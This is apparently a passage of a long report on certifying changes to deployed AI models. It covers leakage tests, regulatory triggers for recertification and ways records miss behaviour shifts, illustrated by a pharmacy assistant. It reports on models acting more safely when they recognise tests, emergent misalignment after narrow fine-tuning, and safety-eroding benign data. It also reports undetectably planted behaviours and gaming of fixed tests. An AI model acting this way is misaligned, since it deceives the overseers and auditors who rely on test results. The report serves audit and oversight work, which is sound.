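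Almost all the certificates are for multiple-choice decisions. They held up fairly well when the models wrote out their answers to the same questions. Anchored models changed 1.6 to 3.4% of these answers, and all six passed at 5% with the second version of the test. Longer reasoning was much noisier. When the old models solved mathematics problems step by step, changing the batch size altered 4.0 to 6.8% of their final answers.

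The method fails for open-ended chat. Usama and Qadir sent 2,000 ordinary chat prompts to each model and had another language model judge whether the substance of the answer had changed. They did not compare its judgments with those of human readers.

| Comparison with the old model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different batch size | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| Tiny random change to the weights | 23.2% | 27.6% |
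| Ordinary updates | 40.3–45.1% | 44.6–51.3% |
| Anchored updates | 23.3–28.5% | 27.6–39.5% |

No version earned a certificate at 5% or even 10%. Usama and Qadir suggest that deterministic serving might help, but the second row casts doubt on whether it would be enough. The models with tiny random changes ran in the same batches as the old model, and over a fifth of their answers still differed in substance. Any real update changes the weights at least a little. Their other suggestions seem more promising. One is to reduce each reply to a few decisions, and the other is to certify only the change beyond what a tiny random change causes. For the pharmacy, the first would mean comparing replies only on whether they contain the kidney warning.

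### Several updates and restored models

Leakage, the share of traffic that changes outside an update's declared region, can add up over several updates. The share that changes outside all the declared regions is at most the sum of each update's leakage, so twenty updates with 5% leakage each could in principle change every decision. When Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates in a row, changes outside all the declared regions reached 4.3% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama. Adding up the four certified limits gave bounds of 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the last model directly with the first gave 5.2% and 6.8%. An operator who restores a model after a series of updates should therefore compare it directly with the version in the certification packet, if that version can still run.

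The definition of leakage does not depend on what caused a change, so an operator could also use it when a model returns with a new safeguard. Before Claude Fable 5 came back in July 2026, Anthropic could have declared cybersecurity requests as the region and treated the choice of answering model as the decision. Running the June and July configurations on the same requests would have shown how many routine coding requests went to Opus 4.8 only under the July configuration. Usama and Qadir tested only changes to weights, so this use is untried. The comparison would require the June configuration or a saved record of its decisions on those requests.

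### DISCERN and the question of harm

A low-leakage certificate does not show whether the changes inside the region are improvements. The pharmacy's new model could pass while giving worse advice about children's doses. DISCERN, a method from *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), tests whether an update has made a model less accurate.

Only questions on which the models disagree can affect the difference in accuracy. In the pharmacy's sample of 10,000, the models disagree on 424, so pharmacists need to mark only those to measure the difference. Suppose they find that only the new model is right on 250, only the old one is right on 130, and both are wrong on 44. Accuracy has then risen by 120 in 10,000, or 1.2 percentage points.

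DISCERN uses this in two stages. If the models disagree on a smaller share of the traffic than the tolerance, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than the tolerance, so nobody has to mark any answers. Otherwise, people mark a random sample of the disagreements, and the software weights each one to account for those left out. Like the envelope test, DISCERN stays valid if the operator watches it continuously. But whether an answer is marked can't depend on how it turned out. If the chain sent answers to its pharmacists only after customers complained, the estimate would be biased.

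At a tolerance of 1%, 56% of the harmless updates that qualified for certification passed without any marking. Those with too much disagreement to pass the first stage needed a median of 327 marked answers, compared with 2,906 when people marked every sampled answer. These savings come mostly from small classifiers, in which harmless updates changed almost nothing. Only 70 of the 785 pairs of old and new models were language models, and the largest had 1.4 billion parameters. Some of these 70 pairs disagreed on up to 31% of inputs, so operators of large language models will probably have to mark answers more often.

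The two methods can give different results for the same update. The ordinary medical update to the Qwen model improved accuracy inside and outside medicine, so DISCERN should pass it given enough data, while the envelope test rejects it for 9.9% leakage. A customer who relied on the old legal answers would care about the second result. DISCERN can give separate verdicts for known groups of questions, but changes that leave a group's accuracy the same would still pass. Neither method covers open-ended chat.

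*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes a related test that limits the decline allowed in each predefined group of questions. It also warns against releasing a model just because a test found no statistically significant decline. If the pharmacy chain checked only ten questions about overdoses, even a serious decline might not reach significance. The chain has to show that any decline is smaller than a stated tolerance, on questions it did not use to choose the new model. If the evidence is too weak, it keeps using the old model.

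## Why a complete packet can miss a change in behaviour

Suppose the pharmacy chain's records are honest and complete. The log has an entry for every fine-tune and every setting, an outside witness holds the hashes, and the assistant passed all the tests in its packet. Its answers can still have changed in ways that none of these documents show. Log entries describe what engineers did to a model, and nobody can reliably predict from them how the model will answer. Attestation doesn't make this prediction possible, because it identifies a model without testing its behaviour.

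### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken that training. Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two models that already refused such requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models did worse on a safety benchmark after fine-tuning than before, although the data looked harmless and was meant only to make them more useful.

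The loss in GPT-3.5 Turbo was greater for some categories of harm than for others, and an average can hide that difference. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of the test requests in each of ten equally large categories. If fine-tuning raises the rate to 22% in one category, the overall rate rises only to 4%.

Both models are long out of date, but the problem remains. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) still describes safety training as fragile and reviews several explanations. According to one, a safe model sits in a "safe basin", a region of possible weights within which small changes leave its refusals intact, and training for another task can move it out of that region. Screening the data gives limited protection because software that detects toxic text can remove openly harmful examples but misses the benign ones that weaken safety. A statement in the packet that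 the chain screened its training data is therefore weak evidence that refusals survived.

Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on benign examples that resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in the direction they pushed the weights. This made the model less safe. *Safety Offset Learning* instead keeps ordinary, harmless answers and rewrites only the instructions, so that the model at first tends to refuse them. It then trains the model to give the harmless answers and studies when the new willingness to answer spreads to harmful requests.

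An overcautious pharmacy assistant might refuse a question about how to "kill" a headache because of the verb. Companies have good reasons to train this kind of refusal away, and customers often ask them to. An auditor who can still run the old model could give it the new training questions and count how many it refuses. A high count would be a reason to repeat the refusal tests in every category, even if the update was meant only for headache questions.

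Qi and colleagues also warn that an attacker could search for the benign dataset that does the most damage. A complete record of training on that dataset would contain only harmless text.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as computer code with security holes, began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

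*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces it in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B by fine-tuning the model on risky financial data.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 |
| Honesty on the MASK test | 56.3% | 46.2% |

The choice of test matters a great deal. A packet with only the honesty result would have shown a ten-point fall, which is worrying but might be mistaken for a side effect of specialising. On the open-ended questions, the model gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. However, the fine-tune was designed to cause misalignment, so this figure doesn't indicate how often ordinary updates cause it.

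Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage also varies from one question to the next, so a short list of test questions can miss much of it. They tried several learning schedules for one narrow fine-tune, looking for one that taught the task equally well and left the model better aligned, and found no strong example. A developer therefore can't count on a different schedule to avoid the problem. A low training loss (the error on the training examples, which engineers routinely log) also doesn't show that the rest of the model's behaviour is unharmed.

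Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text, helped to predict how well aligned its answer to a given question would be after the narrow training, using only activations from before that training. A tester with access to these activations could concentrate on the questions most at risk of misaligned answers, though the study has shown only that the signal exists in the models it examined.

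### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the financial example, a careful reader of the training data could at least have noticed the bad advice. Subliminal learning leaves the reader nothing to notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues:

1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to have some trait, for example to be obsessed with cats.
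2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Its output never mentions cats.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. Sometimes it has picked up the trait, and one such answer began "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. They also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model from Google.

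Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular way of training adapters. If that is right, the training method recorded in the log would give an auditor a useful hint about the risk. The explanation would be hard to confirm for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

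A fondness for cats is harmless, but a teacher model could have worse traits, and companies often train models on text that other models wrote. If the pharmacy chain buys 10,000 synthetic customer questions, a hash of the file proves which questions the chain used but gives no information about the model that wrote them. The log should also name the snapshot that generated the data and include the instructions it received. An auditor who later learns that the teacher was faulty can then find every model trained on its output.

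### Compressed models with the same score

Compression saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, and companies often justify it by showing that accuracy barely changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that this is weak evidence because, as with fine-tuning, the answers that become wrong can be nearly offset by the answers that become right.

Compression can change many of a model's answers without changing its score, because wrong answers are less stable than right ones. The model tends to give wrong answers when its two leading options are close together, so a small disturbance can change them. Gains can therefore offset losses, even though a model usually has more right answers to lose and a changed answer becomes right only if it lands on the one correct option. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. If compression spoils 3% of the right answers and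 corrects 12% of the wrong ones, the model loses 24 right answers and gains 24. The score is still 80%, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarises two further studies with similar findings. Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit compression lowers a model's confidence in the right answer, mostly where that confidence was already low. Rababah and colleagues compared models with versions compressed to between 8 and 2 bits, and found that moderately compressed versions behaved differently from the originals even when accuracy appeared unchanged.

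A packet for a compressed model should therefore state how many decisions changed. If the developer reports only how far the probabilities moved, the choice of measure is important. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends total variation:

TV = ½ × the sum, over all tokens, of |old probability − new probability|

If "may" falls from 50% to 45%, "can" rises from 30% to 37% and "will" falls from 20% to 18%, the differences add up to 14 points and TV is half that, 7%. Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average TV. An average TV of 7% would therefore suggest that the most likely token changed at a little over 7% of positions.

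KL divergence, the more common measure, is less reliable for this purpose. It grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a few large shifts can dominate the average. Suppose one compressed model shifts 10% of the probability at every position, while another shifts 40% at only one position in ten. The second model's average KL divergence is about 1.6 times the first's (16 × 0.1), but its average TV is only 4%, compared with 10% for the first. When compressors tested on different models and texts had clearly different rates of change, KL divergence ranked them wrongly in 11% of cases and TV in 1%. KL divergence did closely track leakage in experiments by Usama and Qadir, but those used a single pool of questions. TV was also inaccurate in a later test, where two new models changed fewer tokens on computer code than it predicted.

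Even a count of changed answers can understate the effect. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) took models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures and compressed them to 4 bits. Only 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%) changed, and accuracy hardly moved. But the underlying scores had shifted towards those the models give when shown an average picture instead of the real one, which suggests that the compressed models relied less on the picture's content. A further small change could then make some of those weakened answers wrong.

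### Faults in the servers

A serving fault can change a model's answers without changing its weights, and even an accurate log entry may describe the cause as a repair. According to Anthropic, its engineers found in December 2024 that servers using Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Some operations ran in BF16 and others in 32 bits, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler fault, which then made some of Claude's answers worse. An accurate log entry for the August change could have read "fixed precision problem, removed old workaround".

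A second entry would have looked just as unremarkable. On August 29 the company made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which greatly increased the number sent to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but the company did not immediately connect them to the change. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of requests for the same model, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, so a test through either service would probably have found nothing.

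The third fault was easier to recognise. For several days, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. But its privacy rules slowed the investigation, because they limit when engineers may read users' conversations. A pharmacy would have similar rules for health questions.

A test can miss a bug if it doesn't start from the conditions that trigger it. In 2026, a bug in Claude Code kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. A test that opens a fresh conversation for each question could never trigger this bug, regardless of the number of questions. According to Anthropic, the faulty change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff.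 Finding the cause took over a week.

OpenAI has had similar trouble with Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation after users complained that the tool had become worse. The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in word selection made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even at 0.25%, a tester would need about 1,200 random sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one affected session.

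Another finding was that Codex becomes less accurate each time it replaces an overlong conversation with a summary and continues from there. More and more sessions were becoming long enough for this to happen. Some users could therefore have got worse results only because their sessions were longer, without any fault in the usual sense. Neither a configuration log nor a repeat of the original tests would have shown this, so the operator also has to keep track of how people use the system.

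The problems have continued with newer models. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) relays a statement that Tibo made on September 12, 2026 about GPT-6 Astra in Codex. OpenAI had removed misconfigured servers that measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic. It had also ended an optional experiment in managing the conversation's memory, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users and could make the model stop early or reply to old messages. A third problem was that the new model too often triggered skills, which are saved instructions that users had written for earlier models. The account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier pattern.

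More frequent tests on the servers that customers actually use would catch more of these faults, and Anthropic promised to run them continuously after the 2025 incidents. Recording which hardware and software produced each answer also helps. OpenAI's team did this for conversations that users reported, and could then trace a bad answer to a particular machine. These records don't need to include anything the customer wrote.

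### Tests that a model recognises

A safety test loses some of its value if the model can tell it is being tested. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can count how often that reasoning mentions being evaluated. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

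Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises the test in 2% of cases, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If it recognises the test in 20.6% of cases, the measured rate is 7.9%. The packet would show misbehaviour falling by about a fifth, but the rate for customers would still be 10%.

Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that mentions of a test had little effect on their benchmark answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions correlate with safer behaviour across models, and that in Kimi K2.5 they caused more refusals on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning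 about being tested made models less likely to act covertly, so some of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may come from better recognition of tests. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, so testers have to measure it each time.

Training records are a poor guide to the risk. The review describes a large increase in mentions of tests in models' reasoning after reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. The log for such a run might contain only mathematics and programming problems. Counting mentions can also miss the effect completely. In another experiment in the review, fine-tuning on invented documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, though their reasoning never mentioned a test. Real documents of that kind, such as system cards and benchmark papers, are public and could easily end up in training data.

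A model restored with identical weights has learned nothing new about tests, so it should be no more likely to recognise one than it was at the first certification. If the model has had further training, the packet should give the share of each version's test answers that mention an evaluation. If that share has changed a lot, a better safety score deserves little trust. Tests built from real customers' requests are harder to recognise, but those requests may rarely involve the dangers that a safety test is meant to check.

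Deliberately concealed changes are even harder to detect. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can hide some behaviours in a model so well that no feasible amount of testing will find them.

### Comparing the internals of two models

Testers who have the weights of both versions can compare the models' activations as well as their answers. They give both models the same text, record the activations at the same point in each, and subtract the old model's values from the new model's. Suppose three of these values are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5 in the old model, and 0.2, 1.6 and −0.5 in the new one. The differences are 0, 0.6 and 0. If the second value rises in the same way on texts about cooking, football and tax, the training has probably changed the model in a way that doesn't depend on the topic.

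Narrow training seems to leave such marks. Zhang and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that the shifts on the training questions were moderately to highly similar to those on unrelated test questions. An auditor could therefore notice the effects of the training on ordinary text without knowing the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) goes further, claiming in its title that the traces are clearly readable. When a provider's training log is incomplete, or an auditor doubts it, comparing activations may be the best available check.

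Measurements developed on the old model may also keep working on the new one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* takes a direction for honesty from the aligned Llama model's activations and adds it to the misaligned version's activations. Honesty on the MASK test rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, above the original model's 56.3%. An auditor who looked only at honesty would have thought the model fully repaired, but misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, so roughly half of the damage remained.

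Finding where a change happened does not always make it possible to fix, either. Saha and colleagues identified the groups of weights that caused the hidden shift in their compressed models, then tried storing selected groups more precisely for each question. On 1,024 separate questions, this did no better than controls with the selection shuffled.

The main obstacle to comparing activations is access. API customers cannot see activations, so the comparison has to be done by the provider or by an auditor whom the provider trusts with the weights. It also requires both versions, which is another reason to archive a model before changing it. An auditor who runs the files on separate machines will not detect faults in the provider's servers. A difference in activations may show that the new model was trained on something related to medicine without showing whether its advice has become better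 or worse. Mixing the narrow training examples with plenty of ordinary text will probably leave a fainter trace, and a developer could do this deliberately to hide a change.

### Which evidence fits which change

No single test covers all of these cases, so the operator has to choose evidence that suits the kind of change. The tests in the table can show that a change had an effect, but a clean result doesn't rule out effects that the test questions couldn't reveal.

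| Change | Records that would show it | Tests that could show its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Hashes of the weights and any adapter; the training data and settings | Refusal tests in every category of harm, before and after |
| Narrow fine-tuning | The same, with the examples themselves open to inspection | Open-ended questions on unrelated subjects; comparison of internals |
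| Training on another model's output | The snapshot that wrote the data, and its instructions | Questions about the teacher's known traits; comparison of internals |
| Compression | The number format; hashes of the old and new files | Answer-by-answer comparison with the original; total variation |
| New system prompt | The full text, with dates | A repeat of the packet's tests under the new prompt |
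| New classifier or threshold | The classifier's version and threshold | Harmless and harmful requests close to the boundary |
| New routing rule or routing fault | The rules, and a label on each answer for the model and server | Repeated requests through each service that customers use |
| Fault in the serving software or chips | Software versions, rollout times and the hardware behind each answer | Continuous tests on the live servers |
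| New handling of long or resumed conversations | The version of the app, and a list of running experiments | Long sessions, and sessions resumed after a break |
| Longer or more complicated use by customers | Statistics on session length and tools | Tests on a fresh sample of real use |
| Better recognition of tests | Saved reasoning from earlier and later tests | The share of answers that mention a test; tests built from real requests |
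| Deliberately planted behaviour | Training records, if the developer kept them honestly | None that is reliable; comparison of internals may help |

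## Deciding when a change requires new certification

The pharmacy chain's packet lapses after any change that the chain did not declare in advance. The chain chose that rule itself, and it is stricter than most laws. Legislators and regulators have their own tests for whether an old assessment still counts, and these tests can give different results for the same change. Three changes at the pharmacy show where they differ:

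- The chain withdraws a faulty update and restores last month's snapshot, with a new classifier that blocks questions about overdoses.
- It fine-tunes the model on 10,000 questions so that it stops recommending adult doses for children.
- It adds the fifteen-word limit to the system prompt.

Suppose that the assistant counts as medical device software, because it gives dosing advice to individual customers.

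### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Before release, these systems need a conformity assessment, which checks them against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CERRE, a system counts as new and needs another assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

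Article 43(4) separately exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined those changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The pharmacy's engineers train their model in batches, so this exemption may not cover their fine-tune. They could still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change planned for in the initial assessment. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if the current user keeps using it.

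It is less clear how large an effect on compliance must be to require new certification. The definition applies when compliance "is affected", but Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the Act, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override it. If courts follow the recital, a model restored on new server software could need a new assessment even though its weights match the certified hash.

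| Change at the pharmacy | Argument for a new assessment | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Restored snapshot with a new classifier | The classifier may refuse to help a parent whose child has just swallowed tablets | The snapshot has already passed, and the classifier makes overdoses less likely |
| Small fine-tune | It changes dosing advice and may change answers on other subjects | The chain planned it in the initial assessment |
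| Fifteen-word limit | It removes the kidney warning | The purpose, the weights and the data are the same |

Whether the classifier requires new certification depends largely on whether an improvement can count. The Act's concept draws on older EU product law, which the Commission's handbook, the Blue Guide, explains. Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new only if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, among other conditions, so a classifier that only lowers the risk would not qualify. But the Act's definition covers any change that affects compliance and does not specify that the effect must be harmful.

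CERRE proposes that official guidance list the kinds of changes that can alter a system's risks. Its own list includes new training, different filters and safety thresholds, and revised system prompts "that unlock new capabilities". The fifteen-word limit unlocks nothing, so a strict reader of that list would miss it. Another example comes closer to the pharmacy's problem. A personnel department lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants, using the settings that the vendor provides. The system's risks may shift although nobody has changed its code or training data. (Apple, Microsoft and other CERRE members supported this series of papers, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents.)

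Article 43(4) exempts planned changes, so a provider has a reason to plan broadly. CERRE describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice. The exemption does not require the provider to state what share of traffic the planned changes could affect, the figure Usama and Qadir want on every certificate.

A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody changed. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The provider recalibrates the first system on newer patients, as its declared plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system now receives ratings in a range nobody validated it for, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. The two systems together could therefore become more dangerous even though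 both keep their certificates.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change its definition of substantial modification or Article 43(4). It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices.

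Systems on the market by those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes. The amendments do not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether the phrase means the same as substantial modification. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. If the pharmacy released its assistant in 2027, withdrew it and restored it unchanged in 2029, the assistant would therefore probably keep its exemption, but adding the new classifier could end it.

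The amendments also require the original provider to help a company that modifies its system and becomes the new provider. The original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Authorities can fine it for refusing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid it.

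More precise rules may come from the Commission, which must issue guidelines on substantial modification under *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's planned documents, and CERRE reported in June 2026 that they were still in development. CERRE recommends that they include examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical devices already does.

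### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have separate duties under the Act. In its guidelines for them, the European Commission (2025) treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that fine-tunes, compresses or restores its own model therefore does not create a new one, but it must keep the documentation up to date. If the model poses systemic risks, the provider must also assess them continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions, which plausibly include returning a suspended model to service.

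A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes a provider only if it causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to the guidelines as quoted by PYMNTS. In practice, the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of calculations used to train it). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls this threshold an "indicative criterion" and adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

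Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original training took. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, they should then use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the pharmacy's model has 70 billion parameters and its 10,000 training questions average 500 tokens each, one pass through them takes about

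6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 16,000 times as high. The new system prompt and the separate classifier do not train the model further, so none of the three changes would make the pharmacy the provider of a general-purpose model.

Compute is easy to estimate but a poor guide to behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions has weakened models' refusals while using far less than a third of the original training compute. This would be a serious flaw if companies treated the threshold as a safe limit for changes, but it is less serious if the threshold only decides who must document a general-purpose model. Abraham and Bucknall note that the threshold also leaves out many changes in the serving configuration. They associate it with Article 25, but that article deals with high-risk systems, so a fine-tune far below the threshold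 can still be a substantial modification of the pharmacy's assistant.

### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise future changes to a medical device when it authorises the device itself. The maker describes those changes in a predetermined change control plan. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on their use for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Usama and Qadir cite these plans, along with the AI Act's exemption, as reasons to develop a test of whether an update stayed within its declared scope.

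| Part | What it contains | Example for the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the maker intends to make | Retraining on pharmacists' answers about children's doses |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release each change | Fresh test questions, a fixed pass mark and a way to return to the old version |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better advice for children, but possibly worse advice for adults |

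The maker can then release a change without another FDA review if the plan covers it, it passes the protocol's tests and the device keeps its intended use. The guidance recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. Changing the plan generally requires a new review. The FDA can also reject a plan that is too broad. A hash published by a developer does not provide this protection.

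The pharmacy's fine-tune would fit such a plan. For a change outside the plan, many makers have to decide whether it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness and, if so, submit it for review. The loss of the kidney warning suggests that the fifteen-word limit would need review. Under older FDA guidance on software changes, if a change only returns a device to its most recently cleared specification, the maker usually just has to document it. A plain rollback would qualify if the FDA had cleared the old version, but the new classifier goes beyond that specification, so the chain would have to assess its effects separately.

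### Software identification numbers for vehicles

In many countries, a type of vehicle needs official approval before manufacturers can sell it. Manufacturers now send software updates to cars years after that approval. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires them to have an audited system for managing updates, and to assess and record whether each update affects any approved system in the car.

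The regulation also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the UN regulation that covers the approved system. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so the R79SWIN identifies all the software relevant to the steering approval. When an update requires an extension of that approval or a new one, the manufacturer must change the number. Inspectors can read it from the car through a standard connection, or the manufacturer can declare the software versions. A register lists the software covered by each number, with data for checking that the software hasn't been altered.

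Unlike a hash, the number stays the same when an update does not affect the approval. AI providers could publish a similar certification number alongside their hashes and change it only when the packet no longer applied. Customers could then see whether an update mattered for certification without interpreting every new hash, but this relies on the manufacturer correctly judging whether an update affects the approval.

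Suppose a car maker restores an earlier lane-keeping model and adds a new filter to its steering commands. If the steering approval needs an extension, the number must change too. The same rule applies to a small fine-tune of that model. A new system prompt for the car's voice assistant would normally not change any number, because no approval depends on how the assistant phrases its answers, but the manufacturer would still have to record the update.

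### US state laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

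The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each company therefore sets its own threshold, but outsiders can read it and compare it with what the company does.

The wording most clearly covers fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. A system prompt or an external classifier changes only the serving configuration, so a developer could argue that the model is unmodified. Anthropic's own criteria would largely determine whether the classifier it added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 required a new report.

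New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach. Colorado took a different approach in its 2024 law on high-risk AI, which lawmakers later postponed. As first enacted, that law defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". This definition depends on the effect of a change, so it could cover a new system prompt as well as a fine-tune. But it covers only discrimination, so the pharmacy's missing kidney warning would probably fall outside it.

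### Triggers for capability, drift and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each of which leads to a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider its legal classification |
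| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The fifteen-word limit would set off the component trigger on the day the engineer added it, and probably the drift trigger as well. This is a clear advantage over rules that depend on compute. The restored snapshot's new classifier would also require disclosure. If the classifier changed refusals enough, it would also set off the capability trigger, even if every new refusal were an improvement.

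The small fine-tune could set off none of the three triggers. The component trigger covers only parts of the serving configuration, so a change to the weights that stays below the capability and drift limits requires no disclosure. Adding the hash of the weights to the list of components would close this gap.

Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative, and they leave open which behaviours matter and how to calibrate the limits. The drift limit has to allow for the self-disagreement floor, the rate at which a model disagrees with itself by chance. If that rate is 1%, a set of 1,000 questions will show about ten differences. If the differences are independent, a daily test with a limit of twenty would produce at most about one false alarm a year, and a limit of fifteen would produce up to about thirty.

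Providers could also game a fixed set of tests by keeping the model's answers to them stable while its other answers changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't expect either to eliminate the problem. Their proposal mainly suits models that a provider hosts itself, since anyone can modify a downloaded model.

### Renewal after changes and on fixed dates

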